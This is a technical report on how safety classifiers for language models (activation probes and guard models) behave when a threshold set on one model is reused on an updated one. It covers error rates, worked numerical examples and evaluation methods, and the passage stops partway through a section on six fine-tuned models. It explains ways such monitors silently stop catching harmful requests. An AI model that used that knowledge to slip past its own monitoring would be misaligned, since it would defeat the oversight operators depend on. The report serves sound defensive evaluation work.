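# Metrics for safety classifiers whose decision threshold was set on a different model

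## Scores, thresholds and why an old threshold gets used on a new model

A safety classifier is a program that reads what a user sends to an AI system, or what the system sends back, and gives each item a numerical score. A higher score means a more suspicious item. The operator picks a cut-off, called the threshold, and the classifier flags every item that scores above it. Depending on the system, a flag may block the request, send it to a slower and more thorough classifier, or put it in a queue for a human reviewer.

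Most safety classifiers for language models are either guard models or probes. A guard model is a separate model, usually a language model itself, that reads text and scores it for harm. It can be used with any model that produces text. A probe is a far smaller classifier that reads the monitored model's activations, the internal numbers that model computes while it processes a text. The model computes these anyway, so running the probe takes almost no extra compute, but a probe depends on the internals of one particular model.

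### The basic rates

Suppose that a service receives a million harmless requests and a thousand harmful ones in a day, and that its classifier sorts them like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| All requests | 10,800 | 990,200 | 1,001,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall or the detection rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. Flagging 800 of 1,000 harmful items gives a TPR of 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags. Flagging 10,000 of 1,000,000 harmless items gives an FPR of 1%. A threshold and the two rates it produces make up an operating point. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged, so an operator who raises it to reduce false alarms may also miss more harmful items.

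Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful, here about 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 800 of 10,800, or 7.4%. More than nine flags in ten are wrong, even with a 1% FPR, because harmful items are so rare. If prevalence rose tenfold and both error rates stayed the same, precision would rise to 44%. FPR and TPR do not depend on prevalence in this way, which makes them the natural pair to check when a model changes.

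Without labels, an operator sees only the bottom row of the table. The operator can tell from the flag count that 1.08% of requests crossed the threshold, but not how many of those requests were harmless.

### Setting a threshold

The usual method needs only harmless items. The operator collects a set of them, scores them all, and puts the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores, so that 1% of the set lies at or above it. That 1% is the nominal FPR, the rate that the operator set the threshold to give. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, write the rule out exactly: the threshold is the smallest score in the set such that at most 1% of the set scores at or above it. With 1,000 harmless prompts it falls near the tenth-highest score, and with 5,000 near the fiftieth. (Some systems flag a score equal to the threshold and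 some do not, which matters only when many items share the same score.)

At a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, a classifier that sees a million harmless requests a day flags 10,000 of them. That is tolerable if a flag only triggers a second check, but probably not if it blocks a paying customer. Operators therefore often set several thresholds on one score. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives the example of a policy that blocks at an FPR of 0.1%, raises an alert at 1% and escalates at 10%.

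*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets the threshold by minimising a weighted average of several error rates on validation data, instead of taking a percentile of the scores. The weights were 50 for flags on ordinary harmless traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for flags on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. A threshold set this way has no nominal FPR, and it depends on the harmful examples as well as the harmless ones.

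A nominal rate also depends on the data used to set the threshold, so the rate in production can differ from it even when the model hasn't changed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude models against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. They set the thresholds of two of these systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, the same systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%.

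Cunningham and colleagues call this step calibrating the threshold, but "calibrate" has two meanings in this literature. In statistics, scores are calibrated when they match probabilities, so that 80% of the items scoring 0.8 are harmful. Expected calibration error measures how far a classifier's scores are from that match. Engineers also say "calibrate" when they mean choosing a threshold to give a stated error rate. Shire and Kim use it this way for their probes and warn that they do not mean probabilities. It is simplest to keep "calibration" for the match with probabilities and to call setting a threshold from a new model's own scores "refitting".

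The two jobs do not need the same data. The probability that a flagged item is an attack depends on how many attacks there are and what they look like, and attackers change both. The FPR depends only on harmless traffic, which is why Berlin treats it as the quantity to hold fixed from one release to the next.

### Three ways an old threshold meets a new model

The source model is the model or classifier version on which the operator set the threshold, and the target model is the one that now uses it. A transferred threshold is one carried over from source to target unchanged. Its false positive rate and true positive rate on the target are the achieved FPR and achieved TPR, which may differ from the rates on the source.

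**A probe stays frozen while the model under it changes.** Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, writes that developers routinely compress a model by storing its weights at lower precision (quantization), fine-tune it, or attach small sets of extra weights and later merge them in. According to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), developers commonly train a monitor once and then keep it fixed through such updates.

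It is easy to see why the scores move. The probe that Shire and Kim studied computes

s(x) = w · z(x) + b

where z(x) holds the model's activations for prompt x at one layer, averaged over the prompt's tokens and standardised with means and spreads from the source model. After an update the weights w, the constant b, the standardisation and the threshold all stay as they were. Only the activations differ, and so the same prompt gets a different score. In the largest rise that Shire and Kim measured, the FPR went from 1.01% to 15.12%. For the service in the table, that would mean about 151,000 harmless requests flagged each day where the operator expects 10,000.

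When an update keeps the model's shape, the old probe and threshold still run without an error message, so a failure can go unnoticed. If the number of activations per layer changes, the probe breaks outright, which is why Shire and Kim had to leave out the step from Google's Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. Duan found that compression did little harm to frozen probes and that fine-tuning often did much more. However, Duan measured how well the scores still ranked harmful items above harmless ones, which does not settle what happens to the false positive rate at a fixed threshold.

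Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the misuse probes Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini, its main language model. Their experiments used a probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and an operator can intervene when the probe's score passes the threshold. It is unknown how often companies replace a model but keep the old threshold, or how often the measured failures occur in production. Shire and Kim cite the Gemini work, but they call a replaced model under a frozen probe and threshold an assumption of their study and make no claim about any particular deployed system.

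**A guard model changes while its users keep their thresholds.** The evidence from practice is better here. Cisco, which sells detectors for attacks on AI systems, describes customers who are moved to a newer detector without knowing it. It writes that if a customer has chosen a tier that flags about 1 in 1,000 requests, retraining should not silently change that rate to 1 in 200 or 1 in 20,000.

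Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured a case. Perspective API is a public service that scores text for toxicity, and researchers had used it before September 2020 to score about 99,000 prompts in a well-known dataset. Pozzobon and colleagues sent the same prompts through the service again in February 2023 and applied the same cut-off of 0.5. The number above it fell from 21,744 to 11,676. These are flag counts and not error rates, so they cannot show whether the newer version raised fewer false alarms or missed more toxic text. They do show that a user who kept 0.5 for those years was running a very different filter at the end. (The service itself is about to disappear: Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day.)

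OpenAI's Moderation API, a free service that other companies build into their products, is an example of a classifier whose users can set their own thresholds. For each text or image, it returns an overall flag, plus a yes-or-no decision and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm. Users can follow OpenAI's decisions or write their own rules based on the scores. In its guide for developers, OpenAI says that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously and that custom policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time", which this report calls refitting.

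OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced scores that better match probabilities and promised that they would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". More consistent scores would make a transferred threshold safer, but it would still need checking, as the guide's warning indicates. There has been little chance to test the promise, because OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) still presents the September 2024 version as the Moderation API's model.

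**The guard model and its threshold stay the same, but the guard model reads a new model's responses.** The text differs because the new model writes at a different length or in a different style, or words its refusals differently. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) grouped responses by the model that wrote them and tested guard models on each group. Meta's Llama Guard had an F1 score (a single figure that combines precision and recall) of 44.4% on responses from Llama 2 and 74.6% on responses from Koala, another chatbot model. Its calibration error ranged from 10.5% to 49.4% across the ten models that wrote the responses.

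This is only suggestive about thresholds, because F1 includes precision, which changes with prevalence. A model that produces few harmful responses can lower F1 even when the guard's FPR and TPR stay the same. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that a guard model trained on responses from a newer, stronger generator did better on a test set of specialised topics and slightly worse on public benchmarks, which the paper attributes to the older models' style in those benchmarks. Style evidently affects the scores, but an operator has to measure how far it shifts the FPR at a fixed threshold.

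### Why the old threshold stays

The most commonly given reason for reusing an old threshold is a lack of labels. To measure the achieved TPR, an operator needs reliably labeled harmful items scored on the target model, and Berlin points out that new attacks are hard both to enumerate and to label. Getting labels is harder still for a guard that reads responses, because the target model must first generate new responses and someone must then judge them.

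Keeping the old threshold is harder to justify for a probe that reads prompts. A prompt keeps its label when the model changes, so the operator can run the old prompts through the new model and score them again. Shire and Kim assume an operator who gets no new labels but still has the harmless prompts used to set the threshold. The operator can measure the FPR using only harmless prompts, even when they can't measure the TPR.

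People also build their own rules on the old scores, so a threshold is rarely set in just one place. It can be in customers' configuration files, in alerting tools and in products that resell the classifier. API7's *OpenAI Moderation Guardrails*, the documentation for a gateway between applications and AI models, shows users how to replace OpenAI's own decision with their own cut-off for each category. OpenAI is responsible for adjusting the threshold behind its own flag, but users who set their own cut-offs take on that job, perhaps without realising it.

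Frequent releases make all this harder. Security teams retrain often because attackers adapt, and Swanda, Chang and colleagues at Cisco acknowledge in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) that it is hard to guarantee consistent behaviour across retrainings. A safe release needs a gradual rollout and enough observations for statistically meaningful results, but engineering schedules usually require much faster checks. Downstream users may not hear of the change at all. Pozzobon and colleagues note that Perspective's maintainers said they could not announce every model update.

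A provider doesn't have to keep the old threshold when the model changes. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, ran a service called ORES that scored edits for likely damage, and it published suitable thresholds along with each model's test statistics. *New models coming to ORES notes August 19th 2016* (Halfak, 2017) gives an example in which a threshold of 0.173 catches at least 90% of damaging edits and one of 0.492 catches at least 75%. A tool could look up the current threshold for catching 90%, so nobody had to update it by hand when a new model arrived. This method fixes the TPR, so it needs a labelled test set for every release. A provider who wanted to fix the FPR could do the same with only harmless items.

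## What a change of model does to the scores

A threshold set on one model gives different error rates on another because the scores change while the threshold stays the same. If every score rises by the same amount, the classifier flags more items, both harmful and harmless, but still ranks them in the same order. If the scores of harmful items fall and overlap more with those of harmless items, no threshold can separate the two groups as well as the old one did on the original model.

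### A linear probe on a changed model

Leaving aside the standardisation step, the probe formula from the previous section is

s = w·h + b

where h is the list of activations, often several thousand numbers. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight in w and adds up the results. Suppose an update changes an item's activations from h to h + d. The probe keeps its old w and b, so the new score is w·(h + d) + b, which differs from the old one by exactly w·d.

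Movement perpendicular to w leaves the score unchanged (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*), so only the part of d that lies along w affects it. Suppose a probe reads two activations with weights (3, 4). A change of (4, −3) in the activations leaves the score unchanged, because 3×4 − 4×3 = 0. A change of (3, 4) is just as large and raises the score by 25.

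The overall size of a model update is a poor guide to how the scores will change. Shire and Kim compared the activations of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B using a standard similarity index, where 1 is a perfect match, and found values of at least 0.993 at every layer they checked. The false positive rate (FPR) at the old threshold still roughly tripled.

Shire and Kim's fine-tuning experiments show why the direction of a shift in activations matters. They trained one Mistral 7B model briefly on general instructions and, separately, on safety data, then scored both resulting models with the same probe. The safety training moved the average activations of harmless prompts less than twice as far as the general training did. Both shifts were nearly perpendicular to w, but their cosines with w were about 0.041 for the safety training and −0.001 for the general training. The change in score depends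 on the distance multiplied by the cosine, so the average harmless score moved more than fifty times as far under the safety training. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training pushes harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side, though they call this an interpretation and not a demonstrated cause.

The effect on a set of scores depends on how d varies from item to item. If d is the same for every item, all the scores shift by the same amount, w·d. If the update multiplies every activation by some factor k, the gap between any two scores also grows by a factor of k, so the scores stretch. If the probe first subtracts the source model's mean activations, as the one in this study does, the scores will generally shift as well as stretch. Neither shifting nor stretching changes the order of the items.

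A rotation is more damaging. Harmful and harmless items differ, on average, along some direction in the space of activations, and a good w points roughly that way. An update can turn this direction away from w. The two classes may be as far apart in the new model as before, but less of that distance lies along w, so their scores overlap more. For two round, equally wide, normally distributed clouds of activations, Tsatsos shows that a rotation by an angle θ leaves the probe with cos θ times its original separation, which is 87% at 30° and 50% at 60°.

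Tsatsos compared four base models with two successors each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's outputs, and measured rotations of 17° to 35°. On the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the angles alone implied. This may be because part of the rotation was in directions that the probes don't measure.

Classes can also overlap more without any rotation. If an update raises some scores and lowers others for reasons unrelated to harm, the scores in both classes spread out while their means stay the same.

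### Retrained guard models

When a developer retrains a guard model, no fixed stretch w and shift b convert the old scores to the new ones. Most guards report a probability p, whose log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). The log-odds rise with p, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other, but shifts and stretches are easier to see in log-odds.

Scores can shift when the mix of examples in the training data changes. By Bayes' rule, an item's log-odds of being harmful are the sum of a term that depends on the item and the log-odds of harm in the training set, which are the same for every item. Suppose 10% of the old training set was harmful and the developer raises this to 50% to give the guard more attacks to learn from. The second term rises by 2.2, from ln(1/9) to 0. An item that scored 0.1 now scores 0.5, and one that scored 0.5 now scores 0.9. A customer who kept a threshold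 of 0.5 now flags everything the old guard scored at 0.1 or more. Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026), in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, prove that rebalancing the classes this way leaves the order of the items unchanged.

The customer can't rely on adding 2.2 to the threshold's log-odds, because that figure assumes an ideal learner. *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers* (2026) studies a closely related technique, in which the developer gives positive examples extra weight during training. In theory, a weight of 9 should raise the log-odds by ln 9, also about 2.2, but the shift in the trained model can differ.

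Changing a single design constant can stretch the scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes a guard that turns each item into a list of numbers and compares it with two small sets of reference lists learned in training, one for safe content and one for harmful content. The guard divides the similarities by a constant of 0.2, so its log-odds can run from −10 to 10. If the next version used 0.1, they could run from −20 to 20.

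The scores can change in these ways even if the new guard is no worse than the old one, because a guard can rank items well without scoring them on a stable or meaningful scale. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard, one of the best guards in its comparison at telling safe from unsafe content, gave much less reliable probabilities than a lesser-known rival, LLaDA-Guard. A developer may also change the scale on purpose, as OpenAI did with its 2024 moderation model. OpenAI's announcement compared the new model with the old one on a measure of ranking, so customers could not learn from that comparison how the change affected a cut-off of 0.5.

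### A worked example

Suppose that on the source model, scores are normally distributed with mean 0 for harmless items and mean 3 for harmful items, both with standard deviation 1. The threshold for a nominal FPR of 1% is then 2.326, because 1% of harmless items score above it. This threshold is 0.674 below the harmful mean, so the true positive rate (TPR) is 75%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random harmful item outscores a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. It depends only on the order of the scores. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation,

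AUROC = Φ(D/√2)

where D is the distance between the two means in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. On the source model D is 3 and the AUROC is 0.983.

The operator now moves to one of four target models and keeps the threshold at 2.326. The last column assumes that 1% of items are harmful.

| Model | Harmless mean | Harmful mean | Standard deviation | FPR | TPR | AUROC | Precision |
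|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1% | 75% | 0.983 | 43% |
| (a) All scores rise by 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 | 9% |
| (b) All scores fall by 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 | 90% |
| (c) All scores double | 0 | 6 | 2 | 12% | 97% | 0.983 | 7% |
| (d) Harmful mean falls to 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1% | 20% | 0.856 | 17% |

In (a), the threshold is only 1.326 standard deviations above the harmless mean, and 9.2% of harmless items score above it. In (c), doubling every score has the same effect as halving the threshold to 1.163, so both rates go up.

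The order of the items and the AUROC are the same on the source model and in (a), (b) and (c), but the FPR ranges from 0.04% to 12%. Only the threshold is misplaced in these three cases. Moving it to 3.326 in (a), 1.326 in (b) or 4.652 in (c) would restore an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 75%. In (d) the threshold already gives an FPR of 1%, but the classifier can catch at most 20% of harmful items at that rate.

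Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, produced both kinds of failure in simulated data. Shifting all the scores left AUROC unchanged but reduced the share of items on the correct side of a fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55%. Weakening the signal relative to the noise, as in (d), lowered AUROC by up to 0.13. The first kind of failure also occurs in real models. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuned models on harmful examples and found that a frozen probe's threshold tended to do worse the further the probe's scores had moved, even where AUROC stayed high.

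Target (d) is the one that a check of the FPR misses. An operator who runs the old harmless prompts through the new model gets an FPR of 1%, as intended, and may conclude that the threshold still works. Counting flags helps little when attacks are rare. If 0.1% of items were harmful, total flags would fall by only 5%, even though the classifier would miss 80% of the attacks instead of 25%.

Halving the separation, as in (d), would take a rotation of 60°, well beyond what Tsatsos measured. But smaller rotations also matter at a strict threshold. Under the cosine rule, a 35° rotation would lower the example's AUROC from 0.983 to 0.959 and its TPR from 75% to 55%. AUROC losses as large as the one in (d) do occur. In Duan's repair experiments, fine-tuning had lowered the AUROC of frozen probes for personal information by 0.13 to 0.15. Most of the signal probably remained in a changed form, since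 retrained probes in a separate check recovered a median of 98% of the AUROC that frozen ones had lost.

### Precision and prevalence

The precision column follows from the two error rates and the prevalence, written here as π:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Precision is the share of all items that are harmful and flagged, divided by the share that are flagged. For the source model, this is 0.0075 / (0.0075 + 0.0099), or 43%. Guéneau and colleagues prove the equivalent formula for the share of flags that are wrong (1 minus the precision) in the limit of a large test set.

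Target (b) shows how misleading precision can be. Out of a million requests, 10,000 of them harmful, the source model's classifier flags about 7,500 harmful and 9,900 harmless ones. After the change it flags about 3,720 harmful and 436 harmless ones, so missed attacks rise from 2,500 to about 6,280. The FPR and precision both improve, with nine flags in ten now correct, and the reviewers' queue shrinks to less than a quarter of its old length. Anyone who watched only the FPR and precision would think the update was a success.

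This happens because the threshold is now further into the tails of both distributions, and the tail of the harmless distribution thins out faster. The FPR falls by a factor of about 23, while the TPR falls only by half. Shire and Kim saw a similar result when they moved a probe from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of Mistral 7B Instruct. Detection fell from 74% to 37%, the FPR fell by about 95%, and AUROC hardly changed.

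Target (a) is at least easy to notice. Flags rise from about 17,400 to 101,000, and more than nine in ten are wrong.

Precision also depends on prevalence. If prevalence on the source model fell from 1% to 0.27%, precision would drop from 43% to 17%, the same figure as in (d). An operator who sees only a fall in precision can't tell whether the classifier has become worse at detecting attacks or attacks have become rarer.

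### Where the example is too simple

Real scores aren't normally distributed, and the difference matters most in the tail, where a strict threshold lies. In eight of nine tests, Shire and Kim found that the 99th percentile of harmless scores after an update was higher than a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put it. If the harmless scores followed a logistic distribution, which has a heavier tail, with standard deviation 1, and the operator again set the threshold for a nominal FPR of 1%, a rise of 1 in all scores would take the FPR to 5.8% instead of the table's 9.2%. A fall of 1 would take it to 0.16% instead of 0.04%.

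Some classifiers' highest scores are bunched closely together. On a public dataset of credit card fraud, Berlin found that the output of boosted decision trees, a common type of classifier, saturated at an FPR of around 0.1%, so a threshold can't be placed precisely below that rate.

Real updates also mix the changes that the example keeps apart. Shire and Kim tested how well a shift and a stretch together explained the FPRs they had measured. They adjusted the harmless scores from before each update to have the mean and standard deviation of the scores after it, then counted how many crossed the old threshold. In their first set of tests, each of which combined one update, one dataset and one layer of the model, the FPR changed by more than a factor of 1.5 in 120 cases. The adjusted scores gave a change within a factor of 1.5 of the measured one in 86% of these cases, but in only 27% when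 the adjustment matched the mean alone. In a second set, the FPR changed that much in 22 cases, and the figures were 77% and 41%.

So the spread of the scores matters as well as their average, and an operator who corrects only for the average will often get the FPR wrong. The method explains a change only after the fact, because it uses the new model's scores on the same prompts whose FPR it reproduces. It also covers only harmless items. Their scores could spread out because of a stretch like (c), which does no damage, or because of noise that makes the classes overlap, and an operator needs harmful examples to tell which.

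Finally, the example gives all harmful items the same mean score, but different kinds of attack score differently even on an unchanged model. Tsatsos chose thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one public test set, but the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another. A TPR measured before or after an update applies only to the kinds of attack in the test set.

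## Measuring the error rates at the old threshold and at a refitted one

To check whether an old threshold still works, an operator has to apply it on the target model and count the mistakes. The count gives the achieved false positive rate (FPR) and the achieved true positive rate (TPR), which describe how the system performs now. The operator can then refit the threshold to the target's scores and count again. The resulting TPR shows how well the same classifier could perform on the target with a well-placed threshold.

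### The procedure

1. Keep the classifier exactly as it will run in production. For a probe, this means the same weights, constant and standardisation. For a guard model, it means the same version and the same instructions. Keep the old threshold as well, with the same rule for scores that equal it.
2. Collect harmless and harmful items that nobody used to train the classifier or to set the old threshold. Split the harmless items at random into a test set and a refitting set, and put all the harmful items in the test set.
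3. Score every item on the target model.
4. Count the harmless and harmful test items that the old threshold flags. This gives the achieved FPR and the achieved TPR.
5. Using only the refitting set, find the threshold that gives the nominal FPR.
6. Apply this refitted threshold to the test set and report both rates again.

It is tempting to skip the refitting set and take the 99th percentile of the test items' own scores. But then 1% of the harmless test items exceed the threshold by construction, and the reported FPR is no longer a measurement. With separate items, the FPR at the refitted threshold might come out at 0.7% or 1.4%, which gives some idea of how well the new threshold will do on traffic it hasn't seen. (How many items this takes is a question for a later section.)

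If the source model is still available, the operator should also score the test items on it, because test items rarely match the data used to calculate the nominal rate. If the nominal rate is 1% and the old threshold flags 1.4% of the harmless test items on both the source and target models, the update did not cause the excess. Without the source model's figure, the operator would probably attribute the excess to the update.

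The source model's TPR at the same FPR is also the natural baseline for the TPR at the refitted threshold. If the two are close, the threshold was merely in the wrong place, and moving it is enough. If the refitted TPR is clearly lower, the classifier separates positives from negatives less well than it did on the source model, at least in the range of scores that matters for this threshold.

### Why the FPR can't be read alone

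The FPR can fall or stay the same even when the TPR drops sharply, as in targets (b) and (d) of the worked example. A release test that requires an FPR of at most 1% would pass both. A two-sided test that requires, say, an FPR between 0.5% and 2% would fail (b), whose FPR is 0.04%, and also (a), whose FPR is 9.2%. It would still pass (d), whose FPR is exactly 1% but whose TPR is only 20%.

Checking only the TPR is no safer. A test that requires a TPR of at least 75% rejects (b) and (d) but passes (a), which has the highest TPR, at 95%. The extra 20 percentage points come with more than nine times as many false alarms. So an operator needs limits on both rates, including a lower limit on the FPR. A very low FPR is worth investigating even when the TPR looks acceptable, because the harmful test items may be easier to catch than the attacks users send.

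An operator without labelled attacks can measure only the FPR, and should treat a fall in it as a warning that the detection rate may have fallen too.

### What "TPR at 1% FPR" means on a new model

Research papers often report a classifier's "TPR at 1% FPR". To compute it, the researcher sets a threshold at the 99th percentile of the harmless test items' scores and finds the fraction of harmful items that score above it. This is a sensible way to compare classifiers because it doesn't depend on anyone's earlier choice of threshold and focuses on the low error rates that operators care about.

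When a paper reports this figure for several models, the researcher usually repeats the whole calculation on each one, including the choice of threshold. The TPR on the new model is therefore measured at a threshold refitted to that model's harmless items. It shows an operator what the classifier could achieve after refitting, but not how it performs at the threshold now in the configuration file.

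The worked example shows how far apart the two can be. The old threshold is 2.326 throughout.

| Model | FPR at old threshold | TPR at old threshold | Threshold refitted to 1% FPR | TPR at refitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1% | 75% | 2.326 | 75% |
| (a) All scores rise by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 3.326 | 75% |
| (b) All scores fall by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 1.326 | 75% |
| (d) Harmful mean falls to 1.5 | 1% | 20% | 2.326 | 20% |

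A paper that tested the classifier on these models and reported only TPR at 1% FPR would give just the last column (75%, 75%, 75% and 20%). Those figures correctly show that the classifier's ranking transfers to (a) and (b), but a reader might well conclude that the old threshold does too. An operator who kept that threshold would flag 92,000 of every million harmless requests on (a) instead of 10,000, and would miss 63% of attacks on (b) instead of 25%.

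Only in (d) do the two TPRs agree, and there the agreement is bad news, because refitting would gain nothing.

A reader can usually tell from a paper's FPRs whether it refitted the threshold for each model or transferred it from the source model. If every model in a table has an FPR of exactly 1%, or the column heading sets one FPR for all of them, the threshold was almost certainly refitted. A transferred threshold produces a different FPR on each model, so a paper that used one has to report those FPRs as results. If the text is unclear, it is safer to assume refitting. Authors could prevent the confusion by writing "TPR at a threshold refitted to 1% FPR on the target" or "FPR and TPR at the source threshold".

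### Actual and minimum detection cost

Speaker recognition researchers have long reported error rates at both kinds of threshold. Their systems decide whether a given person is speaking in a recording, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run public evaluations of them since 1996. The latest was in 2024, according to *NIST SRE24 Deeper Analysis*, a call for papers from the speaker recognition conference Odyssey 2026.

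In the plan for that evaluation, NIST (2024) combines the two error rates into one cost:

C(θ) = P_miss(θ) + β · P_FA(θ)

Here θ is the threshold, P_miss is the share of true matches that the system misses (1 minus the TPR), and P_FA is the share of false alarms among non-matches (the FPR). The weight β is

β = (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − π) / π

where π is the prevalence, the share of trials in which the person really is speaking. NIST sets the two costs equal and uses prevalences of 1% and 0.5%, which give β = 99 and β = 199, and averages the two results. The same two values appear for NIST's 2018 evaluation in *LEAP System for SRE19 CTS Challenge* (2020). The scale is easy to read, because a system that never flags anything has a miss rate of 1 and no false alarms, and so a cost of exactly 1. Anything above 1 is worse than having no system.

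NIST also fixes the threshold in advance. Each system must output a log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the recording is if the person is speaking than if they are not. Flagging a recording has a lower expected cost than not flagging it when the likelihood ratio exceeds β, so the threshold is ln β, about 4.6 for β = 99 and 5.3 for β = 199. The actual detection cost is the cost at this threshold. The minimum detection cost is the lowest cost any threshold would have given on the same test data, and finding it requires the test labels.

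For a safety classifier, the cost at the transferred threshold corresponds to the actual cost. Suppose that 1% of items are harmful and that an operator considers a missed attack 8.25 times as bad as a false alarm. Then β = 99/8.25 = 12. On the source model of the worked example, an item with score s has a log-likelihood ratio of 3s − 4.5, which reaches ln 12 at s = 2.328. The old threshold of 2.326 is therefore very close to the one that minimizes this operator's cost. On target (a), the same threshold gives a cost of 0.047 + 12 × 0.0924 = 1.16.

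| Model | Actual cost at 2.326 | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| (a) All scores rise by 1 | 1.16 | 0.37 |
| (b) All scores fall by 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| (d) Harmful mean falls to 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The gap between the columns shows how much of the cost comes from a misplaced threshold, while a rise in the minimum cost shows that the classifier separates the classes less well. In (a), the operator would do better to switch the classifier off than to keep the old threshold, but refitting the threshold would make the classifier as useful as before. In (d), the threshold is fine, but the classifier is nearly worthless for this operator.

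*HLT-NUS Submission for 2020 NIST Conversational Telephone Speech SRE* (2021) reports the same gap in a real system. On 2018 development data, the system's minimum cost was 0.317 and its actual cost was 0.323, so its threshold was close to ideal. On data from the 2020 evaluation, the minimum cost was 40% lower, at 0.190, but the actual cost at the threshold in force was slightly higher, at 0.343. The recordings had changed rather than the system, but the two costs can be compared in the same way when a model changes.

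A single cost doesn't show which error rate went up, and the comparison depends on the weights. If the operator weighted a missed attack 20 times as heavily as a false alarm, (a) would have a cost of 0.50 at the old threshold and (b) a cost of 0.63, reversing their order. The cost is useful once somebody has decided how to weight each error, but the two error rates should still be reported with it.

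NIST's scheme also requires developers to adapt to a fixed threshold, so a team that changes its system has to put the new scores back on the expected scale. Providers of guard models with many downstream users are in a similar position, since they can't edit their customers' thresholds.

### The expected performance curve

An ROC curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. Bengio and Mariéthoz (2004), in *The Expected Performance Curve*, objected to a popular way of comparing person-authentication systems because it compares levels of performance that the systems cannot all reach at once. Bengio, Mariéthoz and Keller (2005), in *The Expected Performance Curve*, extended the argument to classifiers in general. In a real application, somebody has to choose the threshold before seeing the test data, but reading a result off an ROC curve means choosing it afterwards. The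 2005 paper compares this to reporting a model's error on its own training data, since the threshold is a parameter fitted to the test set.

The choice of threshold can change which system looks better. Bengio and colleagues compared two models, A and B, on a speaker verification task, and B's curve appeared better everywhere. But when they chose each model's threshold on separate validation data, A had the lower average of false acceptance and false rejection rates on the test set. They report seeing such reversals several times.

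Their alternative, the expected performance curve, uses a criterion with an adjustable setting α. For each value of α, the evaluator finds the threshold that best meets the criterion on a development set, applies it to the test set, and records the result. The criterion can be a weighted sum of the two error rates or a target for one of them. For example, it can be to minimize the distance between the FPR and α, in which case α is the nominal FPR.

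In the original method, both sets are scored by the same model, and the two can still disagree because each is a finite sample. Bengio and colleagues remark that real applications often add a mismatch in conditions, which the procedure should reflect. A change of model is such a mismatch. To measure it, an operator can choose each threshold from the source model's scores and record what it does on the target. For the worked example, this gives:

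| Nominal FPR | TPR on source | FPR on (a) | TPR on (a) | FPR on (b) | TPR on (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 46% | 1.8% | 82% | 0.002% | 14% |
| 1% | 75% | 9.2% | 95% | 0.04% | 37% |
| 10% | 96% | 39% | 99.7% | 1.1% | 76% |

The same shift in scores raises the FPR by a larger factor at a stricter threshold. On (a), the FPR is about 18 times its nominal value at 0.1%, nine times at 1% and four times at 10%. Under Berlin's policy of separate thresholds for blocking, alerting and escalating, the FPR would be off by a different factor at each tier, and by the most at the tier that blocks users outright. An operator with several thresholds therefore has to measure the FPR at each one. The loosest threshold is the easiest to check because it produces the most flags to count, but the factor measured there would be too low for the others.

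Bengio and colleagues also show that when the thresholds come from the test data, the average error over all these settings is a simple function of the area under the ROC curve. That area therefore summarises the error at refitted thresholds, but the relation no longer holds when the thresholds come from elsewhere.

### A frozen probe on six changed models

Lee and colleagues measured a probe's performance at the old threshold and at a refitted one, using six open models before and after fine-tuning. They trained a linear probe on the original model's activations to tell 200 harmful prompts from 200 harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned model's activations on the same prompts. They tested probes at four depths in the network and three fine-tuning runs per model, for a total of 72 cases.

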